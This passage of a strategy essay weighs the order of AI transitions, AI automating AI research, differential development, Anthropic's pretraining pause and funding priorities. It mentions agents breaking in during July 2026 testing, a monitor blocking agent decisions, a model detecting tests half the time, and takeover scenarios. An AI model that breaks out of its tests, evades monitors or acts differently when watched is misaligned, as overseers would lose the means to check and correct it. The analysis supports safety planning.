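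So far, Christiano has the better record on how AI would develop. AI has taken over AI research in stages, and coding assistants have passed through every level from nearly useless to very good. But he underestimated the pace. He guessed that revenue from OpenAI's coding tool might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would make it at most $320 million by 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. That covers all their products, but even 1% of it would be about three times Christiano's figure. Economic output has stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected, though the boom Christiano predicted could still come.

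### How fast AI improves once it does the research

If automating AI research makes progress many times faster, agents could advance faster than almost any process of adoption, but if it makes progress 20% faster, the rest of the world has much more time to change.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic has since begun to measure how much of its research AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the share led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous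 in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

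The effect on progress is much smaller. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents' working time grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. But on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated 14 points a year since late 2024, so progress is about 17% faster. METR estimated a larger effect for Anthropic, with scores rising 1.9 times as fast. The companies, periods and methods all differ, so it's hard to say which figure is closer to the truth for the industry.

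A modest speed-up now doesn't rule out a very large one later. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time at all, Anthropic's research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the limit would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. (This treats the shares as shares of time and ignores the computing power that experiments need, which could hold research back much earlier.)

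Judgement may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic looked at research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. Its best model's suggestion was better than the person's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. When the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although some who worked on early training developed ideas with an AI agent.

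Anthropic thinks this may not matter much, because most progress comes from trying many small improvements, and AI is already good at that. In one experiment, its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the ideal one, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Narayanan would expect this result, since he thinks AI is good at work that a computer can check and much worse at creative work that a computer can't check.

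### How long adoption takes

The answer depends on what we count as wider change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks. Although the measures differ, both suggest that adoption is broad but still shallow.

Even heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily replace workers. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that the clinic has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. One possible reason is that cheaper scans lead doctors to order more. The fall in jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI is evidence that it does replace some workers, but total employment has changed little.

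The best evidence that adoption can be sudden comes from software. Programmers made about one billion changes, or "commits", on the code-sharing site GitHub in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. That doesn't mean they were producing 14 times as much useful software, and programmers are unusually keen on new tools. Still, a forecast based on 2025 would have been badly wrong within months, so we should be cautious about assuming that lawyers or accountants will take decades to adopt agents.

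### Whether dangerous agents need wide deployment

Slow adoption delays a danger only if the danger requires adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) later explained that their argument about slow adoption applies to the labour market and not to misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. The risk of an attack depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

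Loss of control may not require wide deployment, since the agents in the July 2026 break-ins were only being tested. AI companies also have huge numbers of agents doing internal work before any customer is involved. In August, about 30,000 were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and agents there made over a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 of these decisions, or more than 20,000 in total. Many of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, so this is not a rate of dangerous behaviour.

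A permanent takeover is harder, because somebody has to keep the power stations and chip factories running. If AI needed millions of robots to replace people there, the world would look very different before the takeover was complete. Byrnes thinks AI could manage it with very little preparation, partly because his hypothetical algorithm would let existing chips run hundreds of millions of AIs as capable as people, but this depends on his unproven guess about computing power. Even if he is wrong, people could pass the point of no return before the robots arrive, as they do in *AI 2027*.

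### Observations that fit several positions

People on each side can find support in much of the same evidence.

| Observation | If agents come first | If wider change comes first | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and total employment are near their trends | The largest effects come after superintelligence | Adoption hasn't reached the point where it speeds up | Organisations need decades to adapt |
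| AI leads more research, but people supply most of the main ideas | Automation of research is well under way | Useful agents can spread before research is fully automated | AI improves mostly at work that a computer can check |
| Many people use AI, but for a small share of their work | A few AI companies matter more than everyone else | Use can deepen quickly | The slowest stage has hardly begun |
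| AI finds software flaws faster than people repair them | More capable agents could do far more damage | Today's AI is already enough for large effects | Misuse doesn't depend on slow adoption |

Future evidence could better show which position is right. If AI research became several times faster while AI still did only a few per cent of work elsewhere, the AI Futures Project's order would look much more likely. If the economy grew 10% a year, or many occupations lost large numbers of jobs, before AI could do research without people, that would favour the view that wider change comes first. And if a company fully automated its research but its models improved little at work that is hard to check, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case.

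Byrnes's version is much harder to test. He expects his new kind of AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so years without any sign of it would be only weak evidence that he is wrong.

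## How one transition changes the next, and whether the order can be altered

The evidence doesn't yet show which order to expect, but people can still ask which order would be best and whether they could bring it about. Nick Bostrom considered this in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared superintelligence with other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, which might let people build weapons atom by atom.

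### Which danger should come first

A safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology couldn't protect them from superintelligence. So people have to survive only one dangerous change if superintelligence comes first and goes well, but if it comes last, they have to survive each of the others too. In a passage quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom expects superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and to reduce many human-made ones.

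Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. On these numbers, developing superintelligence first would be better, even though it is more dangerous.

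This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom pointed out that if it comes last, people have longer to work out how to control it. In the example, the two orders are equally risky if the extra preparation cuts the risk from superintelligence to 11.1%. If preparation cuts it further, nanotechnology should come first.

The argument also depends on a superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone, anywhere, from misusing nanotechnology. Whoever directed such a system would hold enormous power, so this order could replace one danger with another. It also offers no protection until superintelligence exists, so if an AI-assisted pandemic is likely sooner, people will have to prevent it by other means.

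### When delay helps and when it hurts

A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from going through a change, and is largely independent of how long one waits first. The distinction seems to be Bostrom's, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. A transition risk is not in itself a reason to hurry or to wait, and waiting helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

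The two can be combined in one calculation. If the state risk is a constant hazard h per year, and the transition has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding both after a delay of t years is:

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

The table uses invented numbers. The transition risk is 20% today. In the columns with preparation, it halves every five years.

| Delay before the transition | State risk of 0.5% a year, no preparation | State risk of 0.5% a year, with preparation | State risk of 2% a year, with preparation |
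|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 years | 78.0% | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| 10 years | 76.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| 20 years | 72.4% | 89.4% | 66.2% |

Every year of delay without preparation increases the overall risk. If the time is used to prepare, the best delay is about 13 years when the state risk is low and about 3 years when it is high. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than that year's state risk multiplied by the chance of surviving the transition. For example, if the state risk is 2% a year and the transition risk is 20%, the extra year must lower the transition risk by more than 1.6 percentage points.

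In an interview with Toby Ord about *The Precipice*, Andy Fitch described state risks as ones to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage as sustainably as possible. Nobody can do both if the technology that would end the state risks also creates the transition risk.

Bostrom thought the state risks were low compared with the risk from AI, which favours waiting. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives Kenzi Amodei's objection. We can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation. Something must therefore stop almost every star from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't an AI takeover, because the AI would spread just as visibly. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would then be worse than they look, and waiting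 would be riskier.

This argument is interesting but a poor basis for policy. We may already have passed the obstacle, for instance if life hardly ever begins. One participant in the reading group also replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then never leave the planet.

A more practical problem is that people may not use the time. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, includes the claim that society will prepare seriously only once work on superintelligence is under way. Recent events give this some support, since Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed one. If the claim is right, a year of delay is worth much more when a dangerous system is nearly ready than decades earlier.

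The present is also riskier than the situation Bostrom described. Attackers can already download capable models, so pausing development of better ones would leave people exposed to attacks using existing models for longer. Vaccines and software patches can reduce the same state risk without superintelligence, so this isn't necessarily a reason to hurry towards it.

### Many transitions, field by field

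Bostrom's comparison treats the arrival of superintelligence as one event. In "Cyborg Periods" (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar argue that there will probably be many AI transitions, because AI overtakes people at different times in different fields. They divide the history of a field into three periods:

- **Human:** people clearly outperform AI, although AI may begin to help a little.
- **Cyborg:** people and AI have different strengths, so teams of both outperform either alone.
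- **AI:** people add almost nothing, or make the results worse.

Chess and Go have been through all three periods. In 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar put programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and work that needs long-term planning, such as running a company, in the human period. Some fields might skip the cyborg period, and some might never reach the last one. AI research at the leading companies is now in its cyborg period, because AI leads part of the work but people still supervise it.

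The fields affect one another. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that specialists tend to see the decisive change in their own field. A scientist can easily imagine automated research producing better methods of persuasion, but automated persuasion could also redirect research by making some ideas unpopular and drawing money and talent towards others.

Two hypothetical worlds show how much the order could matter. In one, AI takes over AI research and the creation of new ideologies before much else. Powerful new movements might then force governments to nationalise the AI companies, or persuade people that handing power to AI is virtuous. In the other, AI first becomes good at manufacturing and at helping people coordinate. People could then use fairly narrow systems to negotiate limits on the power of later ones, and a coalition might become strong enough to enforce those limits.

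Kulveit and Hadshar suggest two orders that would reduce existential risk. One is to automate coordination faster than power, so that AI helps people reach agreements before AI systems hold much economic or military strength. The other is to automate alignment research faster than AI research in general, so that methods for controlling a new system exist before it is built.

Getting alignment research ahead looks difficult. It needs many of the same skills as other AI research, such as programming and running experiments, but its results are often harder to check. A computer can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but nobody has a comparable test of whether it would stay honest when it could gain from deceiving people. Without intervention, companies will probably automate the work that is easier to score first. It is harder to judge who is ahead on coordination, because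 nobody publishes a regular measure of how much AI helps people reach agreements.

The cyborg period may be the best time to act, even if it is short. People working with AI can do more than people could before, know more about what advanced systems are like, and still make the decisions. Once AI dominates a field, it may be too late to change direction. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore recommend practising now with mixed human-AI teams in the fields where automation has gone furthest. They also doubt that anyone can predict the path well enough to plan it, so they would put more effort into learning to correct course.

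### Bringing forward tools for judgement and coordination

Forethought thinks people may be able to choose the order of transitions to some extent. Its main proposal is to bring forward AI that helps people understand their situation and act together. It thinks a silent intelligence explosion, in which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, would be unusually dangerous because people would face it without this help. If such an explosion is fairly likely but not certain, speeding up other kinds of AI that contribute little to superintelligence could prevent it.

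Forethought has in mind something more like background infrastructure than a tool people use for a particular task. Early versions might be buggy experiments. Later ones might change how people interact, as social media did, without much effect on who holds power. Eventually the change might be comparable to literacy or liberal democracy.

Such tools could reduce a later danger by making agreements easier. Two governments may fail to agree on slowing AI because each expects different consequences, or because their negotiators never find terms that both would accept. Forecasts that both sides trust would help them agree on the consequences, and AI mediators could examine far more terms than diplomats can.

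Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loss of control has a 20% chance without an agreement and an 8% chance with one. If better tools raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to 25%, the overall chance of loss of control falls from 18.8% to 17%. The benefit is modest because there is still a 75% chance of no agreement. It would be smaller if the tools produced agreements that nobody could enforce. Good forecasts can't replace the technology needed to verify that a rival has stopped training.

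In an online discussion of Forethought's article, a reader objected that a government would probably get powerful forecasting and planning tools before the public did. If it had authoritarian tendencies, it could use its better strategic insight to make its power permanent. It wouldn't have to mislead anyone, and the public might never learn that the tools existed.

Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the article, agreed that this was a danger. She replied that building the right kind of application isn't enough, because it also matters who gets access and who adopts it. In a further reply, Forethought's side asked when a tool can counter its own misuse. Checking whether a plan would concentrate power is often easier than devising one that does, which gives defenders an advantage if they have the same tools. Similarly, if coordination tools help one group collude against everyone else, everyone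 else has a strong reason to organise against it.

The same reply acknowledged the limits of this defence. Someone with far more computing power might be hard to stop even if everyone had the tools, and people can disguise a plan so that nobody knows what to check for. The defence also works only if most plans are visible, but the reader was worried about a government acting in secret. The reply makes a good case for spreading such tools early, despite the conflict between spreading access and restricting it, but doesn't solve the hardest version of the problem. In the invented example, early access by one government would cancel the benefit if it raised the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by 1.8 percentage points.

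It may also be hard to develop coordination tools sooner without developing AI agents sooner. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI agents will negotiate, sign contracts and trade on people's behalf. This could make it much easier to pay for public goods and reduce shared risks. If this is handled badly, most economic activity could end up taking place between agents, with no people overseeing it or benefiting from it.

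### Differential development and its limits

These proposals are generally called differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones by accelerating the protection, slowing the danger, or both. In a hypothetical case, a protective technology is four years away and the danger it guards against is three.

| What people do | Protection is ready | Danger arrives | Which comes first |
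|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 4 | Year 3 | Danger |
| Delay both by a year | Year 5 | Year 4 | Danger |
| Do all the work at half speed | Year 8 | Year 6 | Danger |
| Speed up protective work by 50% | Year 2.7 | Year 3 | Protection |
| The same, but the dangerous work also gets 20% faster | Year 2.7 | Year 2.5 | Danger |
| Pause only the dangerous work for 18 months | Year 4 | Year 4.5 | Protection |

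Slowing all the work equally doesn't change the order, and it lengthens any unprotected period. At half speed, a one-year unprotected period lasts two years.

The main problem with differential development, shown in the fifth row, is that protective and dangerous technologies often share inputs such as chips, general-purpose models and skilled researchers. For example, a better coding agent can repair software flaws or exploit them.

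Bostrom's book uses computer hardware as an example of a shared input. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises the argument, faster chips bring superintelligence closer, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they have built, and give small and careless projects a better chance. But the same progress made the internet possible, and much AI risk research depended on it. Bostrom judged further hardware progress to be bad on balance, partly because existing computers already seemed good enough for communication and debate. *Superintelligence 27* counters that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines, and that useful progress is often hard to foresee.

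Work on one technology can also advance another. Some people hoped that brain emulation, a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer, would be a safer route to superhuman intelligence because the copy might keep human values. But research on emulation could produce AI that uses only some of the brain's methods and has none of its values. Even if emulation succeeded first, people might still face a second transition when someone built a more powerful artificial system. By the same arithmetic as for nanotechnology, if emulation has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the later risk from 20% to less than 11.1%.

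The other weakness is that changing an order deliberately requires forecasting roughly what it would otherwise be and how each technology would affect the others. The case for or against brain emulation depends on at least half a dozen such judgements, and an error in one of them could reverse the conclusion. Differential development is easiest to defend when it promotes a protective technology that has few dangerous uses and would help in almost any order. Stockpiled masks are a good example, while AI that improves strategic planning is a much more doubtful one.

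### Slowing the most advanced AI

A slowdown in AI would rarely affect everything equally, though. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while people kept finding new uses for existing ones. A pause at the frontier would therefore postpone superintelligence while the economy and how people make decisions kept changing. This could reverse the order of transitions, so that wider change comes before agents instead of after them. Attackers would also keep learning to use existing models.

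Work on vaccine factories, courts and election laws doesn't depend on the next model either, so a slowdown gives it time to catch up. Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026 for pacing AI so that risk prevention could keep up.

Two months later Anthropic tried a small version of this. It postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights against theft and improving its alignment. He calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety hasn't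 improved enough by January.

The six-week delay probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland reports that they arrive a median of two to three days later in the AI Futures Project's model, which is about 5% to 7% of the delay, although he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to more capable AI doesn't stop.

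Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work, though both distributions are wide. Because the wait applies to every new model, it repeatedly interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next.

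The count of days doesn't show that Anthropic slowed some work more than other work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will join them, including leaders of capabilities research. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait. If the new security is ready before the next model exists, Anthropic will have put protection ahead of one danger, the theft of that model, even if dangerous AI in general is delayed by only three days.

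Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus. That makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. Even Tech Trenches believes something was moved. But the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic would have released the model any sooner without the delay.

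Fudan University summarises a proposal for a joint, verified pause by laboratories in several countries. The rationale is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the others safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

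They also disagree about what a law should restrict. Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This rule would fix the order directly, because the capability couldn't arrive until the protection was ready. But a regulator would have to know when the protection was good enough. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI's testers couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce a cap without judging whether the protection was good enough, but the capability could still arrive before the protection was ready.

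## From an expected order to priorities

A funder who expects a large cyberattack in 2028 and a seizure of power in 2033 still has to decide which of them to spend money on. That depends on how likely each one is, how much the money would help, and how bad the outcome would be. A simple rule multiplies the three for each scenario:

priority = probability × leverage × value at stake

The table below uses invented numbers. Leverage is how much an effort helps if the scenario happens, measured here as the number of percentage points by which $10 million lowers the chance of disaster. The value at stake is how much better it is to avoid the disaster than to suffer it. Some authors count the value at stake as part of leverage, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.

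| Danger | Expected year | Probability that it arises | Leverage | Value at stake | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 2028 | 60% | 0.2 points | 1 | 0.12 |
| Biological attack | 2030 | 20% | 1 point | 10 | 2.0 |
| Seizure of power | 2033 | 10% | 0.5 points | 30 | 1.5 |

The cyberattack is both the earliest danger and the most likely, but it has the lowest priority. Companies already spend heavily on security, so another $10 million achieves little, and most victims recover. The cyberattack would rank above the biological attack only if the money lowered the chance of disaster by more than 3.3 percentage points.

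The formula doesn't include timing, but timing affects the other factors, mainly leverage. If a danger is close, few other people have time to work on it. If it is distant, others may deal with it later, perhaps with much better AI, but some preparation takes so long that it has to start now.

### What can wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) partly accepts the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only problem worth working on today. Their reasoning is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. According to the paper, a problem can wait unless it will arise before AI can help with it, or the opportunity to solve it will disappear before then. The paper also makes an exception for work that would bring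 AI's help forward, improve it or give more people access to it.

Drug discovery by human scientists can mostly wait. If AI will soon do it far faster, their work today matters only for the years before that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse say much the same about nanotechnology, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

An agreement to share power has to be made before either side wins. For example, the United States and China might each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner would control everything. They could agree that the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%. If each country values a share of power at its square root, so that the first tenth is worth more than the last, the deal is worth 0.67 to each of them, compared with 0.5 without it. But once one country has won, it gets 0.89 from keeping the deal and 1 from breaking it.

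The deal therefore has to be binding, and both sides have to sign it before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, and suggest that AI could help. That help might come too late, because AI good enough to enforce the deal may not exist until one side is clearly ahead.

Work to prevent people from seizing power can't wait either. A group that took control with the help of moderately advanced AI would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI could take over more easily with powerful people on its side. This is a good reason to think that a seizure of power by people will become possible first, but it doesn't show which of the two is more likely to happen.

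*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities for AI strategy research, goes further and recommends postponing questions about the later stages of AI unless there is a specific reason to study them now. It also recommends a little low-effort work on these questions in case postponing them is a mistake. Its rough guess is that research capacity in AI strategy will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

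People can apply the same test to the same field and get different answers. The essay recommends postponing most questions about who should own distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on space law now, because they expect countries to make major new agreements by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years. These positions are compatible if the urgent work concerns asteroid mining and the precedents it sets, and the division of galaxies can wait.

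Toby Ord objected to using the test as a filter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do at least 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. Work on the question today then keeps about half its value. If the chance that AI does that much work is 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth. A researcher's best project on a late-stage question might easily be more than twice as good as their best project on an early one, so a 50% chance isn't enough reason to switch to the early one.

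Ord also doubts that people can often be more than 90% sure that AI will do the work in time. AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, the best systems might be available only inside one company, or people might need the answer early to win support for it. The reply in the essay's defense was that higher confidence is sometimes reasonable. For example, before the industrial revolution, people could have safely predicted that far more thought would go into space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

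Even so, Ord's arithmetic is a better guide to dividing work among many researchers. If two questions are equally important and each doubling of effort brings the same benefit, one that AI has a 50% chance of answering should get half as much work as one that AI won't answer.

### Why early dangers deserve extra weight

Forethought argues that later people can work on later transitions, but only people working now can affect the early ones. It is also easier to predict what will happen soon and what would help.

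Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on this argument. The paper compares safety work for a world where roughly human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with work for a world where it comes "later", 20 to 70 years away:

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each world, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less in a crowded field. For problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of a solution. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so each extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller field.

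Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios, and their medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 multiply to 3.3. So although they thought AI was much more likely to come later, by their estimates work for the early case was about three times as valuable.

That calculation assumes that today's work doesn't lead anyone else to join in. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field which is 1% larger today stays 1% larger for good. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was three times as much for the later case, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work for the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably between the two results.

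Neither result is reliable, because the individual estimates varied so much. Combining the lowest estimates for the three ratios gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The probabilities are also out of date. "Soon" meant by about 2035, and Greenblatt's median for fully automated AI R&D is now 2031. If soon and later were equally likely and the other medians hadn't changed, work aimed at early AI would be worth more than work aimed at later AI under both assumptions, by factors of 15 and 3. The other medians have surely changed, since many more people work on AI safety than in 2015, but the case for concentrating on later AI is much weaker than it was.

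Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gave a reason not to do specialised work too early. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then discover that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specialised research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

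Other kinds of work, such as training and correcting a mistaken strategy, are better done early. An hour spent recruiting might lead to 100 hours of work later. Money, political influence and supporters are also worth gathering early, because if plans change, people can redirect them to whatever turns out to matter.

Ord therefore recommended recruiting and planning first and leaving most of the specialised research until later. But he relied on a survey in which AI experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. If that date is much closer, it may already be time for specialised research.

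The argument for prioritizing early dangers is weaker when later ones take longer to prepare for. Suppose one danger will arrive in three years and takes one year to prepare for, while another will arrive in eight years and takes seven. People can wait two years before starting on the earlier danger, but only one year for the later one.

Hiring more people doesn't always help, because some steps have to follow others, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. But some defences against dangers from AI, such as new drugs and treaties, can take much longer. A reader of *Which questions can’t we punt?* made a similar point about disease monitoring. Better AI may speed up thinking about strategy, but it can't instantly build and install equipment.

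### Takeover risk and the value of what follows

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, examines whether people can do more good if advanced AI arrives soon than if it arrives later. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI R&D and sets aside how likely each one is.

| Fully automated AI R&D by the end of | Likely leader | The world at that point | Progress afterwards |
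|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (short) | One of today's leading American companies | Much like today's, with little use of AI by governments or by industries other than software | Very fast, driven mostly by better software |
| 2035 (medium) | Probably the US, possibly China | AI at today's level or better has had a decade to spread | Probably slower |
| 2045 (long) | The US or China, about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy and society | Probably slower still |

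MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The other is to improve the future that people get if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups or helping people reason better. If S is the probability of avoiding takeover and F is the value of the future without one, the expected value is S × F, and the effect of a small improvement is roughly:

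F × (increase in S) + S × (increase in F)

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator would ruin the future anyway, so that work is more valuable when such a dictatorship is unlikely. Work to prevent dictatorship is likewise more valuable when AI is unlikely to take over.

To estimate F, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probabilities of clearing four hurdles, assuming that AI doesn't take over and that people have cleared the earlier ones.

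| Hurdle | 2027: Taylor, MacAskill | 2035: Taylor, MacAskill | 2045: Taylor, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war, ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
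| People reflect well on their values and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, F | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but only the ratios affect the comparison. Taylor's future is worth 1.29 times as much on the medium timeline as on the short one, and MacAskill's is worth 1.54 times as much. Averting a takeover is therefore worth about 30% to 50% more if AI R&D is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the medium timeline still comes out best.)

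The last two hurdles account for most of that advantage. If only the first two counted, the medium timeline would be better by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. But the last two are much harder to estimate. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the final one. The estimates also depend on contestable political and moral views. Both expect worse values and more concentrated power if China leads, and MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values.

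MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline first. Before doing the calculation, they had expected longer timelines to have better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly because they judged Chinese leadership more likely on long timelines.

The 30% to 50% figure is useful as a threshold. Someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the medium timeline should concentrate on the short timeline only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well pass this test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, with so little time to start organisations or train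 staff. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and remain under human control.

For work on improving a future without takeover, they tentatively favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because they expect takeover to be less likely then and the improvements therefore more likely to matter. They can't tell whether the improvements would also be easier to make on these timelines. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but today's safety researchers would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI, especially if that was a government.

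Readers still have to account for the probabilities. A forecaster who thinks automation in 2027 is three times as likely as automation around 2035 should favour the short timeline, even if averting a takeover is worth 50% more on the medium one. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts could support odds like that, while the expert panel's dates suggest that the medium timeline is more likely than the short one. The 2027 scenario also ends in little more than a year, so only work that can produce results within months is still relevant to it.

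### The case for short timelines

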